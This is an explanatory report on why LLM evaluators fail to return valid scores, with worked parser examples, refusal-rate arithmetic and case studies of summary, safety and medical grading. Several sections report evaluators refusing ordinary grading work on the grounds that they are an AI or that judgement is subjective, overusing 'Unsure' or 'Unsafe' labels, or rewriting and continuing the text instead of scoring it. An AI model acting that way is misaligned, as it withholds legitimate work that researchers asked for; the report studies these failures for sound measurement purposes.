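# Invalid outputs from LLM evaluators: refusals, unrequested rewrites and continuation of the text being judged

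## How a language model grades text, and what counts as an invalid answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used these models to grade text, including summaries, translations and the output of other language models. The grades are used in benchmark rankings and in training new models. A model that grades text is an evaluator (many papers call it a judge), and the text it grades is the candidate text.

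The main attraction of using a language model as a grader is its low price. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) put the cost of rating 1,600 news summaries at about $3.20, against roughly $60 for one human annotator. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran 396,900 grading calls for an estimated $660. Nobody reads that many answers, so a short program called a parser has to find the score in each one. Some answers contain no score.

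### One grading call

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a short summary hangs together. She writes this:

> Read the summary below and rate how well its sentences fit together, from 1 (badly) to 5 (very well). Answer with one digit.
>
> Summary: The council met on Tuesday. It voted to close the old bridge. Repairs will last until 3 May.

The first paragraph is the instruction and the rest is the candidate text. Her program joins the two and sends them to the model as a single request. The model generates its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the model follows the instruction, its whole answer might be "4". The parser looks for a digit from 1 to 5 and stores the 4 next to the summary. If it finds no such digit, it marks the score as missing.

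Nothing in this process forces the model to produce a digit, even though it is instructed to. It generates whatever text its training makes likely after that instruction.

Several settings affect what comes back. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that goes in front of the user's message, often to give the model a role. Gao and colleagues tried one that told ChatGPT it was a human annotator who rates summaries. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability of choosing it at temperature *T* is

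*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

As the temperature *T* falls towards zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, and by convention a setting of zero means always choosing that token. Most grading studies use zero, but this does not guarantee the same answer twice. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent evaluators identical prompts twice, and one DeepSeek model at temperature zero repeated its coherence rating on only 63% of items. So a score that is missing on one run may well appear on the next.

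A token limit caps the length of the answer, so an evaluator that reasons at length can hit the limit before it gives a score. Gao and colleagues allowed 256 tokens, and Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed 1,024. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, allowed 16 for a bare number and 512 when they asked the model to reason first.

A base model has learned only to predict how a text continues, so if it is given half a recipe, it will write the other half. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions. They also wrap each message in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Evaluators can also grade without the template. In *VoirDire* (2026), they receive raw text that ends with "Total rating:", so that a number is the natural continuation. If the raw text had ended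 with the last line of a summary, another line of summary would have been just as natural. Chat training should make a model less likely to continue the text it is judging, though Gao and colleagues saw ChatGPT, a chat model, do so. Some prompts mark off the candidate text to show where it ends. Xu and colleagues, for instance, put a labelled line before it and another after it.

The bridge prompt has the evaluator grade one text at a time, while other prompts have it pick the better of two. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), covers both with one formula, *R* = *J*(*C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C<sub>n</sub>*), where *J* is the evaluator, the *C*s are candidate texts and *R* is the result. Grading is pointwise when *n* = 1 and pairwise when *n* = 2. The result may be a score for each text, a ranking, or a choice of the best.

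### Verdicts, and the ways to miss one

A verdict is an answer that gives one of the allowed scores or labels. The bridge prompt allows the digits 1 to 5. An answer that gives none of the allowed scores or labels is an invalid output.

Researchers choose the allowed values, so the same word can be valid in one study and invalid in another. Mikhailov and colleagues let their evaluators choose A, B or a tie. The pairwise prompts in Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark offer only A and B, so a reply of "Tie" is invalid there.

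In a verbal refusal, the model writes that it will not or cannot grade: "I am unable to judge the quality of this summary." In a provider refusal, the company that runs the model marks the call as declined and often returns no text. Bellibatlu and colleagues list the labels that different interfaces give as the reason for stopping: "refusal" in Anthropic's, "content_filter" in OpenAI-style interfaces, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" in Google's. A program that checks for only one company's label will report a refusal rate of zero for all the others.

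A rewrite is a new version of the candidate text given instead of a grade, for example "On Tuesday the council voted to close the old bridge until 3 May." A continuation extends the candidate text in the same voice, for example "Drivers will have to use the ring road until then." Gao and colleagues listed both as invalid answers in 2023.

Malformed output is a completed answer that the parser cannot turn into a verdict. Xu and colleagues found grades in words ("Score: high"), numbers off the scale, ranges such as "7–8", and answers that ran out of tokens before the score. Many providers offer structured output, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed set of fields. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends it as standard practice because free-text answers are prone to parsing errors. But *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026)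 reports evaluators that returned correctly formed fields with nothing useful in them, so the answers could be parsed but gave no score.

Verbal refusals, rewrites and continuations usually contain no score, so a parser can't distinguish them from malformed output. Separating them requires a human reader or a second program built for the purpose. This makes published categories hard to compare. Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, count as refusals only the calls that a provider flagged, so they would count an evaluator's plainly worded refusal as malformed output.

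A wrong score can still be a valid output. If the evaluator gives the bridge summary a 1, most people would disagree, but the output is valid because 1 is on the scale and the parser can read it. An evaluator can return valid scores almost every time and still be inaccurate. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 evaluators to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, no evaluator's malformed rate went above 0.8%, but the most accurate one matched the human rating on only 45.2% of items. A program that always answered "4" would have matched on 34.8%.

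### Hard cases, and how the parser settles them

Real answers can be hard to classify under these definitions. Gao and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT sometimes added an unrequested explanation. A person would still count "4" followed by a paragraph as a verdict, but whether a program does depends on its rules, and two published sets of rules show how much these can vary.

The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), built for 1 to 5 ratings, looks first for a number in a box, then for one in bold, then for one in double brackets, and then for one with a label such as "score". If all of these fail, it takes the last standalone whole number on the scale. Xu and colleagues accept a number only at the start of the answer or straight after "Score:", and they treat a range as a failure. The table applies both rules to possible answers to the bridge prompt, with Xu and colleagues' ten-point scale reduced to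 five points.

| Answer | Last-number rule stores | Start-or-label rule stores |
|---|---|---|
| "4. The sentence about 3 May comes abruptly." | 3 | 4 |
| "4 or 5" | 5 | nothing |
| "Two stars" | nothing | nothing |
| "Disjointed, and not fit to print." | nothing | nothing |
| "On Tuesday the council voted to close the old bridge until 3 May." | 3 | nothing |

The first and last rows are worrying because the last-number rule stores a false score in both. In the first, the evaluator gave a valid grade of 4, but the rule stores a 3 taken from the date. In the last, the evaluator rewrote the summary and gave no grade, but the rule still stores a 3, so the rewrite is counted as an ordinary middling score instead of an invalid output. The stricter rule avoids both mistakes, but it would also reject a clear answer like "I would give this a 4".

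Evaluator outputs often contain numbers other than the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies evaluators that also take images as input, gives "Step 2" and "5 charts" as examples from the reasoning before the score. Its search therefore looks first for the literal label "Score:", then for the word "score" or "rating" with a digit nearby. A manual check of 300 outputs found no errors, which suggests the method works for the three evaluators and the prompts tested but is little evidence that it works for others.

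"Two stars" is the most arguable case. It clearly means 2, and a human or a parser with a list of number words would store it as 2. Under either rule in the table, though, it is malformed output, and the parser is as much at fault as the evaluator. One workaround is to use a second language model as the parser. *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026) gives a prompt instructing the model to return the score it finds in a report on a piece of research, or −1 if there is none. If the report has no overall score but rates originality, rigour and significance separately, the model should return the average of the three, so the stored score may be a number the evaluator never wrote. The second model may also fail to follow its instructions, and the paper acknowledges that the prompt does not always work.

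A harsh critique with no number is clearly invalid, but it is harder to say which kind of failure it is. "Disjointed, and not fit to print" suggests a 1, or perhaps a 2, and choosing between them would be the researcher's judgement rather than the evaluator's. Mikhailov and colleagues explicitly rule out inferring a verdict from free text in their parser. Gao and colleagues collected a ChatGPT answer that contained an apology, a description of the summary as inaccurate and incoherent, and a request for a new one. They filed it under refusals to evaluate. On the definitions used here it is malformed output, because it gives a clear opinion of the summary and never declines to grade it.

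An evaluator's failure rate can depend heavily on the rule for what counts as invalid. Mikhailov and colleagues report two figures for each evaluator. Strict format compliance allows no text beyond the requested lines, unless the prompt also asked for reasons. The valid-verdict rate counts every verdict their more forgiving parser can recover. When prompts asked Claude Sonnet 4 for one verdict and no reasons, its strict compliance was 72.9% and its valid-verdict rate was 99.8%, so the same answers had a failure rate of 27.1% under the first rule and 0.2% under the second.

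A parser can also misread a valid verdict. The first results in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) showed 190 answers marked CORRECT, none marked INCORRECT, and perfect initial accuracy on trivia questions for a very small model. These results were too good to believe, which gave the bug away. The parser was matching the "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT", and the fix was to match whole words and test for INCORRECT first. The invalid rate would not have revealed the bug, because every output was valid.

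### A rate out of what?

An invalid rate is the number of invalid outputs divided by a denominator that varies between papers. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 a thousand requests, each asking which of two medical passages was more relevant to a query. They received 583 verdicts, 249 provider refusals and 168 malformed answers.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
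|---|---|---|
| Requests that brought no verdict | (249 + 168) / 1,000 | 41.7% |
| Requests that the provider marked as declined | 249 / 1,000 | 24.9% |
| Malformed answers, out of all requests | 168 / 1,000 | 16.8% |
| Malformed answers, out of requests the model did not decline | 168 / 751 | 22.4% |

All four figures are correct, but they call for different remedies. Someone who treated the 41.7% as a formatting problem would reword the prompt, even though refusals account for about 60% of the missing verdicts. (The paper's text gives 24.7% for refusals, slightly less than its counts imply.)

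When one request asks for several scores, the invalid rate also depends on whether it is calculated per score or per request. Mikhailov and colleagues' joint prompt asks for five verdicts, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and they divide by the number of verdicts they expected. If 20 out of 100 such requests came back with one verdict missing, the invalid rate would be 20 in 500, or 4%, even though 20% of the requests were incomplete. Mikhailov and colleagues then average the rates over seven languages with equal weight, so the 86 Spanish comparisons count for as much as the 1,242 English ones. An evaluator that gives invalid answers only in a language with few comparisons will therefore have a higher invalid rate on this average than in a plain count of all its answers.

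Averages over few items need the most care. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese language model, used Claude as the evaluator on a test with six safety questions. Claude's interface returned a refusal on two of the six, whatever the candidate text contained. The program computed the safety average from the remaining four, and the original report did not show that a third of the category had gone ungraded for every model. The corrected version prints the number of scored items beside each average and counts the evaluator's refusals separately.

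## Four kinds of invalid answer in a 2023 study of summary grading

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao et al., April 2023), published a few months after ChatGPT's release, covers invalid answers in only a few sentences and two small tables. It lists four kinds, with an example of each, and gives the invalid rate for four versions of one grading prompt. The highest rate was about 1%. But the two prompts with the highest invalid rates also lowered one measure of grading quality from a high value to around zero, and the paper doesn't explain why.

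### The summaries and the prompts

ChatGPT graded summaries from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which collected 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 automatic systems for each of 100 news articles. Experts rated every summary for relevance, consistency (whether its facts agree with the article), fluency and coherence. The systems were much weaker than today's, and one summary printed in the paper describes an incident "caught on camera camera camera".

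Gao and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT, with temperature at zero and answers capped at 256 tokens. In their plain prompt, they asked for ratings of all four qualities in one answer, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and then gave the article and the summary. They didn't specify a layout for the answer. They report that "some simple rules" were enough to extract the scores from nearly all answers, but they don't list the rules. Where they found no score, they stored "not a number" (NaN), a standard marker for a missing value.

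Even valid answers could include text the prompt had not requested. For a garbled football summary, ChatGPT gave each of the four qualities a 2, then added an "Overall score: 2" and a paragraph of explanation. The experts' average scores for the same summary ranged from 1.00 for consistency to 3.00 for fluency.

The other three prompts were variations on the plain one:

- One added a definition of each quality. It also used the dataset's own word, "consistency", where the plain prompt had "faithfulness".
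- Another had the definitions plus numbered steps: read the article, read the summary, rate it. This template opens with "Imagine you are a human annotator now."
- The last set a system prompt: "You are a human annotator that rates the quality of summaries."

### The four kinds

The paper's first kind is "refuse to evaluate". The example is the apology discussed earlier, which under this report's definitions is malformed output rather than a refusal. In it, ChatGPT criticises the summary on all four requested qualities, so a reader could guess at four low scores. ChatGPT seems to have treated the task as deciding whether to accept the summary, and rejected it.

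The second kind, "not evaluate as required", includes an actual refusal. ChatGPT writes that as an AI language model it cannot evaluate summaries, because this "requires subjective judgment". It then offers feedback on coherence, fluency and relevance instead, and begins by calling the summary poorly written. The answer is a verbal refusal under the definitions used here, even though it still assesses the summary's quality.

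The third kind, "write a new summary", starts with almost the same disclaimer, but ChatGPT then offers a summary "that is more accurate and relevant" and writes one about the referee Mark Clattenburg. The answer is both a verbal refusal and a rewrite, so it could be counted as either. Gao and colleagues classified it by what ChatGPT produced in the end, which is reasonable but leaves the refusal out of the count.

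In the fourth kind, "continue to write the summary", ChatGPT gives no disclaimer and doesn't comment on quality. The example begins mid-sentence with "land movement overnight", then gives the dimensions of a mass that has risen from the sea. The paper doesn't print the summary that ChatGPT was grading, but it probably broke off mid-sentence. Since the templates put the summary last, the prompt would have broken off there too, and finishing the sentence would have been a natural way to continue. The example also mentions a length of "1,000-1,640ft", and a parser that accepts any standalone digit from 1 to 5 could take the 1 before the comma as a score.

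Gao and colleagues give these as examples of "common" invalid answers, so there may have been others. They don't say how many answers fell under each kind or which prompt produced which example. The first two examples probably came from the prompt with numbered steps, because both contain the phrase "the proposed summary", which appears in those steps ("Read the proposed summary") but not in the plain prompt.

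In two of the four examples, ChatGPT declines on the grounds that it is an AI. Two of the four prompts described it as a human annotator, which may have provoked the disclaimer. But without the full set of invalid answers, nobody can check whether the disclaimers came from those two prompts.

### From rates to counts

The counts in this table are inferred, because the paper reports the invalid rates as proportions, to four decimal places, and doesn't state the denominator. If the denominator is the 6,400 single scores (1,600 summaries times four qualities), all four rates correspond to whole numbers. It can't be the 1,600 answers for the prompt with definitions, whose rate is 0.0003, because one invalid answer in 1,600 would be 0.0006.

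| Prompt | Reported rate | Missing scores out of 6,400 | Equivalent in whole answers out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0000 | 0 | 0 |
| With definitions | 0.0003 | 2 | 0.5 |
| With definitions and steps | 0.0106 | 68 | 17 |
| With system prompt | 0.0013 | 8 | 2 |

The counts of 68 and 8 are both divisible by four, which is consistent with ChatGPT giving none of the four scores in 17 answers and 2 answers respectively. The count with definitions, 2, is not divisible by four, so at least one answer must have included some scores and omitted others. None of the four kinds of invalid answer describes a partly graded answer.

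Two invalid answers are too few to show that the system prompt affected the invalid rate. If it had no effect, both would still fall in the system-prompt run by chance a quarter of the time, since the plain run was the same size. And if the plain prompt's true failure rate were one in 800, the rate seen with the system prompt, a run of 1,600 answers would still contain no failures about 14% of the time.

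Seventeen failures against none is much stronger evidence. If each failure were equally likely to land in either run, all 17 would land in a given run about once in 131,000 tries. But this assumes the failures were independent, and they may not have been. Each article has 16 summaries, so the 17 failures could have come from as few as two difficult articles, which would make them little stronger as evidence than two independent failures. The paper doesn't report which articles or systems were involved.

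Even if the increase is real, its cause is unclear. Definitions alone produced almost no missing scores, so they are unlikely to be the cause by themselves. But the prompt with steps also introduced the human role and reworded the task. The steps, the role, the rewording or some combination of them could be responsible.

The system-prompt run is a weak test of the role on its own. It assigned much the same role without the steps and got only two failures, but OpenAI told developers in *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* that gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 generally gave less weight to the system message. The role may therefore have had less effect there than it would have had in the user's message. *The role of system prompts*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes documentation saying that the company planned to train later models to follow system messages more closely, so the low failure rate here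 is a poor guide to how a system prompt affects a newer model. Later studies of prompt wording have more failures to analyze.

### The fall in system-level correlation

Gao and colleagues measured grading quality by how well ChatGPT's scores agreed with the experts'. They used Spearman's *ρ*, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With no ties among *n* ranked items,

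*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks.

*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) gives the standard definitions of two correlations for the 1,600 summaries in SummEval (NLG is natural language generation). For the system-level correlation, a researcher averages each system's scores over the 100 articles, then compares the evaluator's ranking of the 16 systems with the experts' ranking. For the sample-level correlation, the researcher compares the evaluator's 16 scores with the experts' scores for each article, then averages the 100 results. The first measures how well an evaluator ranks the systems overall, and the second measures how well it ranks summaries of the same article.

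In each cell of the next table, the system-level correlation comes first and the sample-level one second.

| Prompt | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.833 / 0.435 | 0.901 / 0.433 | 0.889 / 0.419 | 0.832 / 0.561 |
| With definitions | 0.786 / 0.471 | 0.877 / 0.453 | 0.606 / 0.347 | 0.802 / 0.568 |
| With definitions and steps | −0.149 / 0.338 | −0.079 / 0.396 | 0.016 / 0.349 | 0.338 / 0.501 |
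| With system prompt | 0.007 / 0.414 | 0.268 / 0.334 | 0.149 / 0.390 | 0.552 / 0.473 |

With the plain prompt, ChatGPT ranked the 16 systems for consistency in nearly the same order as the experts. With steps added, its ranking had a slight negative correlation with theirs, and with the system prompt it had no relation to theirs. Yet the sample-level correlation for consistency fell only from 0.435 to 0.338 with steps and 0.414 with the system prompt. This is odd because averaging over 100 articles should remove noise, so an evaluator that ranks summaries moderately well within each article would normally rank the systems better than this.

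Definitions on their own did little harm outside fluency, and they helped ChatGPT tell two of the qualities apart. Its fluency and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.960 without definitions and 0.843 with them. (*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) later found that more detailed criteria hardly change how language models grade.)

### Could the missing scores be to blame?

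Gao and colleagues don't say how they handled the NaN values when they averaged each system's scores. Their footnotes link to other groups' code but not to any of their own. What follows is therefore conjecture, though the published numbers rule out some possibilities.

The missing scores may explain the collapses in system-level correlation. The plain prompt had no missing scores and the best system-level correlations for every quality, while the collapses occurred with the two prompts that lost whole answers. A missing score affects only one article in the sample-level calculation, but it can do far more damage at the system level. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, the average of any list that contains a NaN is itself NaN, so one missing score could turn a system's average over all 100 articles into NaN. Seventeen missing answers, if spread widely enough, could do the same to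 the averages of all 16 systems.

The missing values would matter much less if the software skipped them. Dropping one of a system's hundred scores moves its average by at most 4/99, or about 0.04 points on the five-point scale. That would only reorder systems whose averages were already nearly equal.

The system-prompt run is a better test because only two answers seem to have been invalid, so at most two systems were affected. Moving one system in a ranking of 16 can lower *ρ* by at most 0.35, for example when the experts' top system drops to last place and the other 15 each move up by one, which makes Σ*d*² equal to 15² + 15 = 240. Two misplaced systems could therefore lower *ρ* by up to about 0.71, but the correlation for consistency fell by 0.83. Missing scores could account for the whole fall only if they also upset the order of the other 14 systems. Some sorting routines do misorder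 other values when a NaN is present, because testing whether a NaN is larger or smaller than a number always returns false.

The average sample-level correlation for relevance fell by 0.10, from 0.433 to 0.334. If the inferred count of two invalid answers is right, they can't account for all of that drop. They affect at most two of the 100 articles, and because a correlation must lie between −1 and 1, they can change the average by at most 0.04. The system prompt must then have changed the valid scores as well, though missing values may have made the collapse worse.

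Other factors could explain the rest. Shen, Cheng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) that language models rate different systems inconsistently and struggle to distinguish those of similar quality. Changing the prompt might then raise some systems' scores and lower others', which would distort the ranking of systems more than the ranking of summaries of the same article.

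Instability in the measure, system-level Spearman correlation, is not a convincing explanation for a fall from 0.833 to −0.149, though the measure may be unstable. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, a later paper with the same lead author, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly split datasets in half and checked whether both halves ranked 32 grading methods in the same order. System-level Spearman was the least consistent of the 12 correlation measures they compared, with an average agreement of 0.485 between halves, against 0.774 for the best. But it reached a respectable 0.756 on SummEval's consistency ratings. In the 2023 study, each expert's ratings also had a system-level correlation of at least 0.84 with the average of the three experts on every quality, although that average includes the expert's own ratings, which raises the figure.

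Anyone with the stored scores could recompute the correlations for all four prompts using only the 1,583 or so summaries that the prompt with steps graded, minus the few that failed under the other prompts. If the collapse disappeared, the missing values had caused it. The scores can't be regenerated with the same model, because OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on 13 September 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

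Gao and colleagues also left the cause of the invalid answers open, writing only that it needed further exploration. By 2024 Gao's group (Gao, Hu and colleagues) was using a much stricter prompt, which asked for a rating of one quality at a time, with a short analysis first and then a new line starting with "Rating:". The group had planned to include open models such as Llama 3 but dropped them because their answers so often failed to follow the instructions.

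## Refusing to score

When ChatGPT declined to grade summaries of ordinary news articles in 2023, its stated reason was that grading needs subjective judgement. In later studies, refusals mostly involve sensitive material, such as crime or medicine. Many come from the provider's safety software, which stops the call, rather than from the evaluator.

### Reasons for declining

A model that responds with a 2023-style disclaimer, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot evaluate summaries", is refusing the task itself. It could give this response to any text, and a different instruction may prevent it.

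Other verbal refusals are reactions to the material being graded. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of safe and unsafe prompts for testing chatbots in ten African languages and English. One is a request for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency. An evaluator grading a chatbot's reply also needs to see the prompt, and it may answer that it won't help with phishing, even though its task was only to grade the reply.

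A provider can refuse a request even if the evaluator would have graded the text. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, programs that detect disallowed content, with several of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can block a request before the model has written anything, or stop the answer partway.

Some items are also impossible to grade. Suppose the bridge prompt asked whether the summary matches the council's minutes but left the minutes out. An evaluator that says it can't tell is right, and the researcher should fix the prompt. Adding "cannot tell" to the allowed labels would also help, because the abstention would then be a valid verdict.

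Models can overuse such a label, though. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. Its DICES datasets involve labeling chatbot conversations for safety, with "Unsure" as an option, and models preferred "Unsure" and "Unsafe" to "Safe". GPT-4o gave a valid label almost every time but agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Its Cohen's κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was between −0.24 and −0.20. Some of the "Unsure" labels may have been reasonable, because a single crowd worker's κ with the pooled human labels was only about 0.3.

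### What the grading program receives

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates three cases. When a classifier triggers a refusal, the response's `stop_reason` field is "refusal". Input that fails validation returns a 400 error. A refusal written by the model comes back as ordinary text.

Classifier refusals are easy to miss because the API doesn't return them as errors. They arrive with HTTP code 200, which means success, and often with no text. In a batch of requests, Anthropic lists the refused ones as "succeeded". A run could lose hundreds of grades and still show an error count of zero. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, some of the text may already have arrived. Anthropic tells developers to discard it, but a parser that looks only at the text could find a "4" there and store it as the grade.

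OpenAI's API has separate signals for filtered content and refusals. OpenAI's *Chat streaming* gives "content_filter" as the finish reason when a filter has removed content. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a "refusal" string for cases where the model itself declines, so the API can also flag a verbal refusal. *Structured Outputs* presents this string as a way to detect safety-based refusals, so a disclaimer about subjective judgement might not trigger it.

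Google's list is longer. The table combines these labels with the ones in Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* and *Safety and content filters*.

| Provider | Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | stop_reason: "refusal" | A safety classifier declined the request or stopped the answer |
| OpenAI | finish_reason: "content_filter" | A content filter removed text |
| OpenAI | a "refusal" string | The model declined |
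| Google | SAFETY | The content may be harmful |
| Google | RECITATION | The content may infringe copyright |
| Google | BLOCKLIST | The content has forbidden terms |
| Google | PROHIBITED_CONTENT | The content may be of a prohibited kind, usually child sexual abuse material |
| Google | SPII | The content may include sensitive personal information |

A program that checks only for Anthropic's refusal label will find no score in an answer that Google has blocked, and will probably record the answer as malformed output. Even a shared library may not combine such labels into one. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software agents, has separate values for "contentFiltered", "guardrailIntervened" and "refusal".

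Blocked answers can also break the program that reads them. When a Google filter blocks a response, Google Cloud empties the response's content field. Daniel, a developer who works with legal documents, complained on Google's forum that responses stopped for RECITATION had an empty content field without the usual role label, which broke programs that expected a strict format.

The grading instruction itself can trigger a refusal. Anthropic's "reasoning_extraction" refusal category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic gives a "reasoning" field in JSON output as a common example. Evaluator prompts that ask for reasons before the score can look much like such requests. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead.

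For most other categories, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends sending the request to another Claude model, which developers can automate. The missing grade then comes from a different evaluator. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so researchers who save it can separate the two sets of grades.

### One answer, several ways to count it

"As an AI language model, I cannot evaluate summaries" is worded as a refusal, but it counts as malformed output under Bellibatlu and colleagues' provider-flag rule. Bavaresco and colleagues report a single rate of valid responses for each model and dataset, so their results would not separate this sentence from other failures. Azime and colleagues combine failed and blocked judgments in one rejection rate. The same answers could therefore produce a low refusal rate in one of these studies and a high one in another.

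Programs that detect refusals from their wording make mistakes too. The evidence comes from chatbots' replies to users, but evaluators' answers pose the same problem. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a simple rule flagged refusals in 212 of 218 replies to harmful requests, and a manual check of the other six found four more with unexpected wording. In tests by Azime and colleagues, an existing multilingual detector scored below 70 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. Their own detector, trained on African languages as well as English, scored above 90. The existing detector reads at most 512 tokens, so it can miss a refusal that comes late in a long answer.

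### Two questions that Claude did not grade

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Claude declined to grade two of the six safety questions in MT-Bench-PT, a Portuguese test with nine categories and scores from 1 to 10. It declined both questions for all six models being compared: the team's final version, the same model before safety training, and four outside models.

On the separate set of 218 harmful requests, the final model refused 97.2% and TeenyTinyLlama, the smallest of the outside models, refused 3.2%. So Claude was probably receiving polite refusals from some models and attempts to comply from others, and the outcome was the same for both.

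The team then searched the project's old grading reports for the "refusal" label and found it in all eight MT-Bench-PT files, where the gap had also gone unreported. The paper recommends reporting the evaluator's refusal rate for each item along with the average score.

The team had no budget for a second evaluator from another company, so the finding covers only Claude. Refusal rates differed so much between providers in the African-language study that another evaluator might well have graded both questions.

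### Unsafe prompts in African languages

Azime and colleagues tried three evaluators to find one that could grade chatbots' replies for safety and language quality. They retried each blocked judgment up to three times to avoid counting temporary technical faults. The table gives the share of judgments that still failed.

| Evaluator | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
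|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% (12 of 350) | 10.8% (40 of 370) | 62.9% (335 of 533) | 70.8% (408 of 576) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% (0 of 823) | 0% (0 of 823) | 5.2% (48 of 931) | 36.3% (354 of 976) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% (0 of 823) | 0% (0 of 823) | 0.1% (1 of 928) | 0.1% (1 of 928) |

Claude's figures are based on about half as many judgments because the team stopped running it early to save money. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, so many of its rejections were probably provider refusals, though the table doesn't separate these from other failures.

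Failure rates differ more between evaluators than between languages. On unsafe English prompts, Claude failed to grade nearly two thirds of the replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on one in 928. Whether unsafe material leads to refusals therefore depends heavily on the model and the safeguards around it.

Gemini's rejection rate on unsafe prompts was also seven times as high in African languages as in English, although the African-language prompts are translations of the English ones. The classifier or the model may handle these languages badly. But the replies being judged also differed. In the main experiment, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 out of 100 for safety in English and 32.2 in African languages. If the replies in the evaluator trial were similar, Gemini was given more harmful or incoherent text in African languages, which could account for some of the extra rejections.

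The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol. Human reviewers checked its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and accepted between 87% and 96% of them, depending on the language and the type of label. Those rates are reassuring, though approving a label is easier than choosing one independently. Sol is also an OpenAI model, and it ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, first. Luna may have deserved that rank, but Claude refused too often to be a useful check on the result.

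### Medical questions in JUDGE-BENCH

In Bavaresco and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave valid answers 99% of the time overall but only 35% on the Medical-safety dataset, which contains 3,701 medical queries from Reddit, each with an answer written by a person or a machine. Its tasks include labelling how serious a query is and how risky an answer is.

Toxic content in general wasn't the obstacle, because GPT-4o's valid rate on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to label for toxicity, was 100%. Nor did every model struggle with the medical material:

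- Mistral-7B gave valid answers 100% of the time.
- Gemini 1.5 and Mixtral-8x22B managed 97%.
- Command R managed 33% and Starling-7B 22%.

Bavaresco and colleagues write that models often refused, and also explained, copied parts of the prompt or tried to help with the medical problem instead of choosing a label. An explanation without a label is malformed output, not a refusal, so the 65% of GPT-4o's answers that were invalid can't all be counted as refusals.

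The proprietary models could write at most five tokens, which makes the two even harder to separate. Five tokens is about enough for "I'm sorry, but" or "The query appears to be", and the second phrase could have been the start of a proper grade. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 1.5 had the same limit.

GPT-4o's 35% is an average over the two tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.37, which implies valid rates of roughly 61% on one task and 9% on the other. (This uses the sample formula for standard deviation, since the population formula would make one rate negative.) Command R's figures imply about 66% on one task and none on the other. So the same evaluator can give valid answers most of the time on one task and almost never on another, even with the same dataset. The published average doesn't show which task had the lower rate.

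Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with a random label, which pulls agreement with human raters towards chance. On Medical-safety, GPT-4o's κ was 0.01, but Mistral-7B, which needed no replacements, had a κ of −0.03, so refusals alone don't explain the models' poor agreement with people on this dataset.

### Does the refusal depend only on the question?

Refusals may change rankings even when an evaluator declines a question no matter which model answered it. The comparison seems fair in that case because every model loses the same items.

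The two ungraded questions in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* support the premise. If each of the six models had lost two of the six questions at random, all of them would have lost the same pair only about once in 759,000 tries. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Tucano2-qwen, one of the outside models, scored 39 points on the four graded questions (an average of 9.75), and the team's final model scored 36 (an average of 9.00). Either model could have scored anything from 1 to 10 on each ungraded question, which is enough to reverse the order.

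The premise itself fails in other cases. In Gao and colleagues' summary study, the system-prompt run seems to have produced just two invalid answers, and each article had 16 summaries. At least 14 other summaries of the same article must therefore have received grades under the same instruction. Either the summary made the difference or chance did. (The two invalid answers may not have been refusals, though.)

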